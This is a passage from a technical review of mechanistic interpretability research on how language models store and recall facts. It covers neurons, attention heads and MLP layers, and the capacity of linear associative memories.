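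Their measurements are harder to dispute. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. They also cite tests of knowledge-neuron edits on facts in two later models, where between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the edits worked, depending on the model and dataset. These neurons mostly fail the test of localisation, because they influence the answer but the rest of the network usually determines it.

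Niu and colleagues also showed that edits don't carry over to related statements, but they tested this with ROME, which alters an MLP weight matrix without selecting neurons. After ROME changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. After another edit made the model write that people with a toothache go to a lawyer, it still wrote that people with "tooth pain" go to the dentist. These failures suggest that ROME is a poor way to change what a model has learned, but they are weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored.

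### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding*, a series of posts by a Google DeepMind team (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), is a more thorough attempt to follow a fact through the neurons. The team tested an open model, Pythia 2.8B, on 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one worked example about golf, then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

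Athletes' names make a good test because many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can retrieve Michael Jordan's sport. The Google DeepMind team found that it does this in stages (counting layers from zero). Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the position of the surname, where the residual stream then holds roughly a sum of the two. The MLP layers from 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector that contains the sport. Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

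To check the last stage, they replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a fixed linear readout, built from that head's OV matrix and the unembedding rows for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. They then removed the rest of the prompt and all attention from layer 2 onward, leaving little more than the name and a stack of MLP layers. By layer 6 this reduced model still got 85 per cent of the sports right. The lookup is therefore loosely localised to a few early MLP layers at one token position, and it happens whether or not the prompt is about sport.

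The aim of the project, though, was to explain what happens inside those five layers, and there it mostly failed. The model has to treat the names jointly. It should give basketball for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan without concluding that a Michael Duncan would play it too. No linear function can do this, because a linear function $f$ of the summed names always satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

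A single neuron can detect a combination of first name and surname. Let $m$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Then $\text{ReLU}(m + j - 1)$ is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons work this way, with each one detecting several athletes and outputting everything the model has learned about the detected athlete in one step.

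The Google DeepMind team tested predictions of this hypothesis and found that they failed. If every neuron worked directly from the names, the five layers should not depend on one another, yet cutting the connections between them did clear damage, especially those from layer 2. The same neurons should also serve every fact about one person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, ablated the neurons one at a time, and compared the effects. A neuron that mattered for one fact was hardly more likely to matter for another. The effects were moderately correlated only for the year the NBA drafted him and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

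They also measured where the names get combined. Their measure, for any quantity in the model, is its average for Michael Jordan, minus its averages for other Michaels and for other Jordans, plus its average for people with neither name. A quantity that is 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, while one that just adds up the two names gives 0. Among neurons that directly affect the sport readout, the neuron's own nonlinear function typically produced only about 23 per cent of the measured value, as earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

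Their other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each pair of names into a vector unlike that of any other pair, as a hash function does, and later layers match that vector to a sport. The MLP layers did break up most of the additive structure of the names. If the early layers only scrambled the names, a linear classifier should not have been able to recover the sport until the later layers, but its accuracy rose from layer to layer, with a larger jump at layer 5. The team thought a partial version of the hypothesis might be true but admitted that it would be very hard to disprove.

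One neuron in layer 5 was fairly easy to interpret. It activated more for baseball players than for the others, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The typical probability of the right answer therefore fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. That is a noticeable effect for one neuron among thousands, but the model could still usually answer without it. The neuron's effect came partly from amplifying a baseball signal that was already in the residual stream. It also activated on "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so "baseball neuron" isn't a full description.

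Nanda and colleagues suspect that there may be no readable steps. Which sport a person plays is close to arbitrary given their name, so a network that has to memorise thousands of such pairs has no general rule from which to build intermediate concepts. They suggest treating the early MLP layers as an extended embedding matrix that maps whole names to vectors, as the ordinary embedding matrix does for tokens, and studying those vectors instead of the process that produces them. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one task in one model, and a failed search can't rule out a structure that nobody looked for.

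### How many neurons a model needs at once

*Fact Finding* was one of several results that made neurons look like an unpromising unit of analysis. Some researchers returned to studying neurons in 2026, and their evidence is strongest for sparsity.

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons had looked less sparse than autoencoder features largely because of how people measured them. Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, where $W_{\text{down}}$ has already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that step gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. The remaining gap with autoencoder features closed when they replaced integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, with a method that treats each nonlinear function as linear around the current input.

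With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, as in "The parents are" over "The parents is", while every other neuron was held at its average activation. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed most of the preference. This is evidence of sparsity and some localisation, but for a grammar rule rather than a fact. The same study also included a factual task in which the model must get from a city to its state and then to the state capital. Small groups of neurons handled separate steps, such as city to state, and steering these groups changed the answer.

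A circuit for choosing between two verb forms can be small even if ordinary text needs far more of the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire measured the more general case in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the model had selected, and set the rest to zero. Loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

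*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published less than three weeks later, reversed the test. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons a model needs to stay within it, in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about twenty times as many per token.

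| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure of 8 per cent also leaves out the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't ablate. Inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are counted. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent.

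The two results are compatible because larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons on each token but a larger number in total. The number probably matters more to someone tracing why a model gave an answer, and 286,000 neurons is a lot to trace. That count may overstate the difficulty, since a strongly activated neuron isn't necessarily an important one, and a better way of ranking neurons might need fewer of them. An answer to one narrow question also doesn't have to involve them all, as the 200-neuron grammar circuit shows.

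Neither experiment tested facts specifically. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and few of those tokens depend on any given fact, so zeroing the weak neurons could erase many rare facts while barely changing the loss. The surviving neurons also differ from one token to the next, so this kind of sparsity doesn't give a fact a fixed location.

### Many neurons, most of them readable

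Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* drew wide attention in October 2026 to the broader claim that neurons are readable. Cammarata counts a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

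Better tools and newer models may both have contributed to the change, but so did the choice of what to count. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak an activation still counts and how broad "one job" may be. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated uses until many of them turned out to come just before the word "boat". That explanation may well be right, but people who keep looking for a common pattern tend to find one, and Geva and colleagues' annotators saw patterns even in random vectors.

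Descriptions that predict a neuron's activations are better evidence. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested, then gave only the description to another model. That model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Its token-by-token estimates of the neuron's strong activations were also good enough to undo 73 per cent of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. The comparison with random text is lenient, because a description as vague as "American geography" might pass even if the neuron responds only to Colorado. The 73 per cent is more impressive, though it covers only the strong activations.

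Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look more specialized than they are. A component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives, so a neuron in an expert that gets mostly legal text will look like a legal specialist regardless of its own weights. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. The Qwen model from the Goodfire study wasn't one of the two, and its router depends much less on which token it is handling.

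Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closest to the original question. They switched neurons off to make a model get a fact wrong, and usually had to switch off many. This is evidence against localisation, in line with the weak effects of suppressing knowledge neurons. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts both distributed and readable. This is more hopeful than the findings in *Fact Finding*, but the two don't quite conflict, because a person may be able to describe what each neuron adds to an answer without knowing how the early layers turned a name into a sport.

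Shone and Dunlap describe what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. To describe the output, they used the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer on average, and translates the result into vocabulary tokens. By this measure, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

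A neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts, as one would expect if a model has to store more associations than it has neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's output is easy to read, but it doesn't distinguish the program from the evangelist. Deleting the neuron to remove one of these facts would risk weakening the other.

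## What attention weights store

Some attention weights store associations, although many accounts of factual recall place the facts in the MLP layers and treat attention as only moving them to where the model needs them. In "The capital of France is", for example, the model predicts the next word at "is", where no MLP neuron can use the word "France" until an attention head has moved information there from the position of "France".

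### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues derive the QK and OV matrices by rearranging the formula for a head's output. Apart from the scaling factor, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j.$$

On the output side, $W_O$ is the same for every position, so it can move inside the sum:

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j.$$

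The QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore sets where the head looks, and the OV matrix $W_O W_V$ sets what it writes. (Many current models also rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so their QK matrix varies with the distance between the two tokens.)

In OLMo 2 7B, each of these products is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but the vectors inside a head have only 128 entries, so each product is a sum of at most 128 rank-one components. Nothing nonlinear happens between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so doubling every number in one and halving every number in the other leaves their product unchanged. Analysts therefore study the product and not the two matrices separately.

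To read an OV matrix in terms of words, one can multiply it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. The result has one column for every token the head might attend to and one row for every token whose score it might raise. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion entries for a single head. For a vocabulary of just France, Kenya, Paris and Nairobi, in that order, two possible heads are

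$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A head with matrix $C$ copies the token it attends to, so attending to "France" raises the score of "France". A head with matrix $F$ raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France" and of "Nairobi" when it attends to "Kenya". Copying is a general rule that needs no information about any country, but $F$ has to store each capital separately because none can be inferred from the others.

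*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) bases a method on this difference. A roughly diagonal block in the expanded matrix suggests copying, and the entries for country names can reveal stored knowledge. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues instead. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score, and a random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The four eigenvalues of $C$ are all 1, and those of $F$ are all 0. In a small model with one attention layer and no MLPs, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, so these heads seem to do a lot of copying. The test isn't conclusive, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to.

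The same kind of model also stored some facts. When "Israel" came earlier in the text and the current token was "K", one head raised the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". The model had no MLP layers, so this association had to be stored in the attention weights and embeddings.

A single head can store only certain patterns, though. The QK matrix compares the current token with an earlier one, and the OV matrix links that earlier token to an output, but neither matrix involves all three. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The same limit applies to facts. If a head attends to a given vector for "France", the question can change how strongly the head attends but not what it writes, so the head can't supply "Paris" for the capital and "euro"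 for the currency. A model that answers both questions needs several heads, or other layers that do part of the selection.

### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how larger models divide this work. They used GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). For each model, they chose about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their account for "The capital of France is" is as follows.

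The early MLP layers first add information about France at the position of "France". Geva and colleagues measured this by ranking the vocabulary against the residual stream vector at the subject's last token and calculating the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached 50 per cent in the upper layers, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position cut the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent.

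Next, information about the relation ("the capital of") reaches the last position, followed by information about the subject. To find this order, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The order was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the prompt.

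Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract "Paris" from the vector for France. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the highest-scoring token in a layer's output matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer did this in 68.2 per cent of prompts, and at least one MLP layer in 31.3 per cent. When they gave the heads the subject's vector from an early layer, before the MLPs had enriched it, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

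The heads help select the answer as well as pass it on. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of roughly 50,000 tokens in the subject's vector, so the head's OV matrix still had to select it from many other candidates.

Some OV matrices contain the pairing of subject and answer itself. In 30.2 per cent of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3 per cent of GPT-J's, Geva and colleagues found a head whose expanded OV matrix had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 these pairings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds of them.

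These percentages are a rough guide to how much the heads store. The check uses plain token embeddings, but in normal use a head reads the enriched vector, so the check will miss heads that respond only to enriched vectors. It can also count a head that only copies, because related words such as "France" and "Paris" tend to have similar embeddings, and a copying head that attends to one may also raise the other's score.

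### Recall as a sum of partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that fact recall is less selective than in the three-step account, where the last position sends out a query and gets back a single attribute. They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of". They calculated how much each head added directly to the score of each possible answer. Because a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, they could also measure the contributions from the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens separately. They found four kinds of contribution.

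*Subject heads* get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation, and they write facts about the subject whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. One head in layer 22 adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Another, in layer 17, turns the enriched vector for the Eiffel Tower into "Paris" and "France" and the one for the Colosseum into "Italy" and "Rome". We would expect this if the question can't change what a head writes for a given subject.

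*Relation heads* have the opposite ratio. On the England prompt, the strongest one raised "London", but also "Paris", "Delhi" and "Dublin". When Chughtai and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those for a different subject, performance on prompts about sports didn't fall on average, so the heads don't seem to carry information about the particular subject.

*Mixed heads* attend to both the subject and the relation in the prompt. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, one such head added about 1.2 to the score of "France" from the subject's tokens and 0.4 from the relation's tokens.

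MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads. On prompts about sports, they raise the scores of many sports by similar amounts, whoever the athlete is.

The subject heads or the relation heads alone may favour a wrong answer, but both raise the score of the right one. If five words start with equal scores, and the subject heads add 2 to "Paris", "Seine" and "French" while the relation heads add 2 to "Paris", "London" and "Rome", then "Paris" ends up 2 ahead of the other four. The softmax makes it about seven times as probable as each of them.

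Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent. (The calculation leaves out several components that lower the score.) Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the prediction while leaving unchanged what it passed on to later layers, so that those layers couldn't compensate. The loss rose by these amounts:

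| Question | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Country of a landmark | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Sport of an athlete | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Main nutrient of a food | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For capitals, removing the relation heads or the MLP layers did the most damage, but neither distinguishes one country from another. The model needs both to produce "Paris", but the link between Paris and France must come from elsewhere. The early MLP layers may well supply it, but the table doesn't show this because its MLP column covers only what MLP layers add directly at the last position.

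The categories are not sharp, and the ten-to-one threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The categories may also depend on model size. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured the right sport for each athlete even though it attended only to the words "plays the sport of". When they blocked attention from those words to the athlete's name, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. Earlier heads had apparently copied information about the athlete to those words.

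### Factual heads and copying heads

Some researchers have looked for factual heads by giving a model prompts that contradict facts it has stored. A prompt might state that Australia's official language is Indonesian and then repeat the sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Ortu and colleagues found a few heads that favoured the true answer and called them factual recall heads. Strengthening these heads' attention to the false word raised the share of true answers to about 50 per cent in both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

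More attention to "Indonesian" makes a model answer "English", possibly because these heads write roughly the negative of whatever they attend to, like the matrix $C$ with its signs reversed. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in the same two models. When the prompt contained true statements instead, the heads worked against the true answer. They suppress copying in general, so they can make a model more factual without storing any facts about Australia.

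However, Campregher and colleagues found that how strongly these heads suppress words depends on the subject area, more so in the larger model. An earlier study had used capital cities to identify similar heads in Pythia-1.4B. Those heads worked less well on other topics, and the singular vectors of their OV matrices were mostly related to geography.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared recall with reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model 30 recall questions, such as the capital of France, and 30 reasoning tasks, including puzzles about the grammar of Chickasaw, a language it has probably seen little of. Disabling the layers, heads and neurons that responded more to recall tasks lowered recall by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2 per cent. Disabling those that responded more to reasoning tasks lowered reasoning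 by 14 per cent and recall by 3 per cent. Disabling random parts lowered each by about 2 per cent.

With 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15 per cent is only four or five answers. The summary that early layers recall and later ones reason also fits poorly with the study's list of consistently specialised layers, in which the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18. Fartale and colleagues claim the same pattern for the Llama and Mistral families, but they report experiments on only the one Qwen model. They also disabled heads and neurons together, so the result doesn't establish whether attention or the MLPs carried the recalled facts.

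### Does attention retrieve and do MLPs store?

Saying that MLPs store information and attention retrieves it is a fair first description of GPT-2 and GPT-J, but it omits the pairings in their OV matrices and the MLP layers at the last position that supply a category rather than a fact. The evidence for it also comes mostly from trained models, where researchers can see which parts a model uses but not which parts could have stored the information.

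In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models while keeping some weights fixed at their random starting values. One task was to memorise 262,144 random pairs, each linking a key to one of 512 possible values. Another was to look up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs given in the prompt, which does not require storing the pairs in the weights.

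| What stayed random | Pairs memorised | Lookups in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| MLP weights | 19% | 100% |
| Query and key weights | 69% | 97% |
| The whole attention pattern | 67% | 11% |

In the last row, each position draws on the others in fixed random proportions, whatever the text. This almost ruins lookup in the prompt but leaves two-thirds of the memorised pairs. Freezing the MLPs has the opposite effect, which is good evidence for a division of labour between attention and the MLPs. Freezing the MLPs also halved the number of trainable weights, but that doesn't fully explain the loss of memory, because the model stored only 1.13 bits in each trainable weight, compared with 2.98 in the full model.

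Still, 19 per cent of the pairs is about 50,000, and guessing would get only one in 512 right. The attention weights and embeddings can therefore memorise a lot without trained MLPs. Freezing the query and key weights (third row) lowered the share of pairs memorised by 31 percentage points, although these weights make up only 8 per cent of the trainable total. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that attention and MLPs work together to memorise, perhaps because attention helps select which neurons respond.

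The query and key weights matter less for ordinary text. On a set of educational web pages, freezing them at random values raised perplexity only from about 21 to 24, while a fixed random attention pattern raised it to 59. The model with frozen weights could still form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Random query and key weights still make attention depend on the text, and the rest of the model can learn to work with them. However, the experiments on memorising random pairs used models with under a million weights, and their results may not apply to a language model learning facts about France.

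In trained models, the division of factual storage between attention and MLP layers may also vary from one model family to another. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, with 100 facts for each. They set attention or MLP outputs to zero at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top predictions were still related to the subject. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the count fell most when they removed the early MLP outputs. In most of the Qwen models, removing early attention outputs greatly reduced it, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models keep much of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

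Another test by Choe and colleagues gave a different result. They disturbed the subject's embedding with noise, restored the model's normal internal vector at one point, and measured how much this helped the model produce the right answer. They then repeated the restoration while holding either an attention or an MLP layer at its disturbed value. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, doing this to the most influential attention layer removed only 8 per cent of the benefit, compared with 84 per cent for the MLP layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 11 and 89 per cent. They trust the zeroing test more, arguing that information can get around a single blocked attention layer.

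A simpler explanation wouldn't require Qwen's attention to store facts. Early attention combines the tokens of a multi-token name, as it did for the athletes in Pythia 2.8B. If zeroing early attention at the end of a name leaves the model with "Jordan" but not "Michael", later layers can't look up the right person, wherever the facts are stored. The difference between model families also isn't consistent, since Llama-3.2-3B behaved like the Qwen models in the zeroing test.

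None of these tests shows which weights changed when a model learned a fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by teaching models new facts. They fine-tuned four models on invented films and their casts, then ran each original model with fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen token positions. When a prompt named one actor and asked for a co-star, swapping weights at only that actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Swapping them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none.

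In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights at the last token alone was enough for the model to retrieve a new fact, even though those weights had never enriched the name. Language models that learn "A starred with B" usually fail to learn "B starred with A", and Nief and colleagues used this to find which matrices retrieve the fact. They trained one model on each pair of actors in both orders and a second model in one order only, so the second learned the task but not the facts in the tested direction. They then copied weights from the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying the attention output matrices and the MLP layers worked almost as well as copying all the attention and MLP weights. Copying the MLP layers without the attention output matrices worked clearly less well.

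Fine-tuning therefore put part of what the model needed for these facts into $W_O$, and much of the rest into late MLP layers rather than the early ones that enrich the subject. Nief and colleagues suggest that the output matrices write a cue that the late MLPs respond to. This route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL seemed to rely most on enriching the name, which fits the three-step account derived from GPT-2 and GPT-J. Facts learned in pretraining may also be stored differently from a thousand invented film records. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty real films, the same two positions together still recovered most of the accuracy, but each did less well alone.

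## How a weight matrix can hold many associations at once

Nief and colleagues' models stored facts about invented films in matrices that already held much other information. Facts can share a matrix only if the model can read out one without too much interference from the rest. The simplest mathematical model of this sharing is the linear associative memory, which dates from the 1970s.

### Adding up outer products

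Suppose each fact pairs a key vector $k$ with a value vector $v$, such as one vector for Kenya and another for Nairobi. (These keys and values belong to facts, unlike the MLP keys and MLP values of neurons.) The outer product $vk^\top$ is a rank-one component that reads $k$ and writes $v$. A linear associative memory adds up one such component per fact:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top.$$

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace this sum to a 1972 paper by Teuvo Kohonen. If every key has length one, multiplying $W$ by the key of fact $j$ gives

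$$Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

If two facts have the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the dot product between the keys is zero and recall is exact. Reading $(1, 0)$ returns $v_1$, and reading $(0, 1)$ returns $v_2$. If we add a third fact with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, reading $(1, 0)$ returns $v_1 + 0.6v_3$, and reading $(0, 1)$ returns $v_2 + 0.8v_3$. The unwanted $v_3$ terms are crosstalk, the error that overlapping associations add to one another.

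Some crosstalk is unavoidable here, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular keys. But a language model doesn't need to get $v_1$ back exactly. It compares the output with every candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. If the three values are perpendicular and have length one, the scores are:

| Key | Score of $v_1$ | Score of $v_2$ | Score of $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
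| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The right answer scores highest every time, so the matrix stores three facts even though its keys have only two dimensions. Storing more associations than there are dimensions by letting them overlap is a form of superposition.

Training can easily produce such a matrix. If the loss is the negative sum of the scores $v_i \cdot Wk_i$ over all facts, its gradient with respect to $W$ is $-\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. A single step of gradient descent from zero therefore gives the sum of outer products, up to a scale factor, as Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*.

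### How many associations fit

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions their dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 at OLMo 2 7B's width of 4,096. When the matrix is applied to one key, each of the other stored facts changes the score of a given wrong answer by about $1/d$, the result of multiplying a dot product between keys by one between values. These changes have random signs and partly cancel, so $n$ facts together shift the score by about $\sqrt{n}/d$. For 100,000 facts in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.08, while the right answer scores about 1.

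The right answer has to beat every wrong one, though, and the highest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical size. For 100,000 facts this factor is 4.8, which puts the strongest competitor at 0.37. The strongest competitor catches up with the right answer when

$$d^2 = 2n \ln n.$$

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this estimate is the exact threshold for random vectors as the dimension grows. A matrix that retrieves every fact exists only when the number of weights per fact is above the threshold. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the formula gives about 630,000 facts, or 27 weights per fact. The plain sum of outer products may store fewer facts than this, since their proof that it works requires four times as many weights per fact.

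The logarithm disappears if the right answer only has to rank ahead of all but a small, fixed fraction of its competitors. The number of facts can then grow in proportion to the number of weights. Such a ranking may be enough inside a transformer, where later layers can finish the selection, as some attention heads do in GPT-2.

An attention head can store fewer associations than a full-rank matrix because its OV matrix has low rank. Nichani and colleagues proved that a $d \times d$ matrix of rank $m$ can store close to $md$ associations, up to logarithmic factors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino and colleagues, 2026) gives the precise threshold for a simplified version of the problem. A head in OLMo 2 7B has rank 128, so by the $md$ estimate it has 1/32 of the capacity of a full-rank matrix, and the 32 heads in a layer together have the same capacity as one full-rank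 matrix.

These counts assume that every key has its own value. When many keys share a value, as when thousands of people were born in London, the capacity of a linear memory can fall from around $d^2$ to around $d$. In the extreme case, there are two possible answers and only the difference between their scores matters. That difference is a linear function of the key with $d$ adjustable numbers, so the memory can't classify many more than $d$ arbitrary keys correctly.

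### Storing facts in attention or in an MLP

A question such as "What is the capital of France?" combines a subject and a relation. Nichani and colleagues studied how large a transformer has to be to answer such questions when each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts to store. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can answer every question if the number of weights in *either* part grows nearly in proportion to the number of facts.

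In the version that stores facts in attention, the QK matrices select the subject and the relation and ignore the other tokens. The OV matrices then map each one to the sum of all the answers compatible with it. "France" adds Paris and the name of the French president, and "capital" adds Paris, Nairobi and every other capital, so only Paris is added by both. Chughtai and colleagues found much the same arrangement of subject heads and relation heads in Pythia-2.8B. In the version that stores facts in the MLP, attention only passes on the sum of the subject and relation vectors, and the MLP maps that sum to the answer.

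The proofs assume that all token embeddings are fixed random vectors, that every question has exactly one answer, and that no two relations share an answer. The last condition holds for capitals and presidents but not for mothers and sisters, since the same name can answer both questions. In the attention version, "mother" and "sister" would both have to raise the scores of a huge range of women's names, and a person's mother and sister would get the same score. That version also needs extra weights if a relation has more possible answers than there are relations.

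Nichani and colleagues then trained small transformers of many shapes on such facts. The number of facts a model could store with at least 99 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of weights. With 1,024 facts, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge the attention layer, or the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100 per cent, as long as enough attention weights remained to find the subject and the relation. So the storage capacity of the two parts doesn't explain why a trained model would store its facts in one rather than the other.

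### An MLP as an associative memory

The most direct way to store facts in an MLP is to reserve neurons for them. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) use perpendicular embeddings and three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. With 4,096 subjects and 4,096 answers, this takes about 50 million neurons, while OLMo 2 7B has 352,256. They chose this layout because it is easy to analyse, and they note that overlapping embeddings allow a layout with far fewer neurons.

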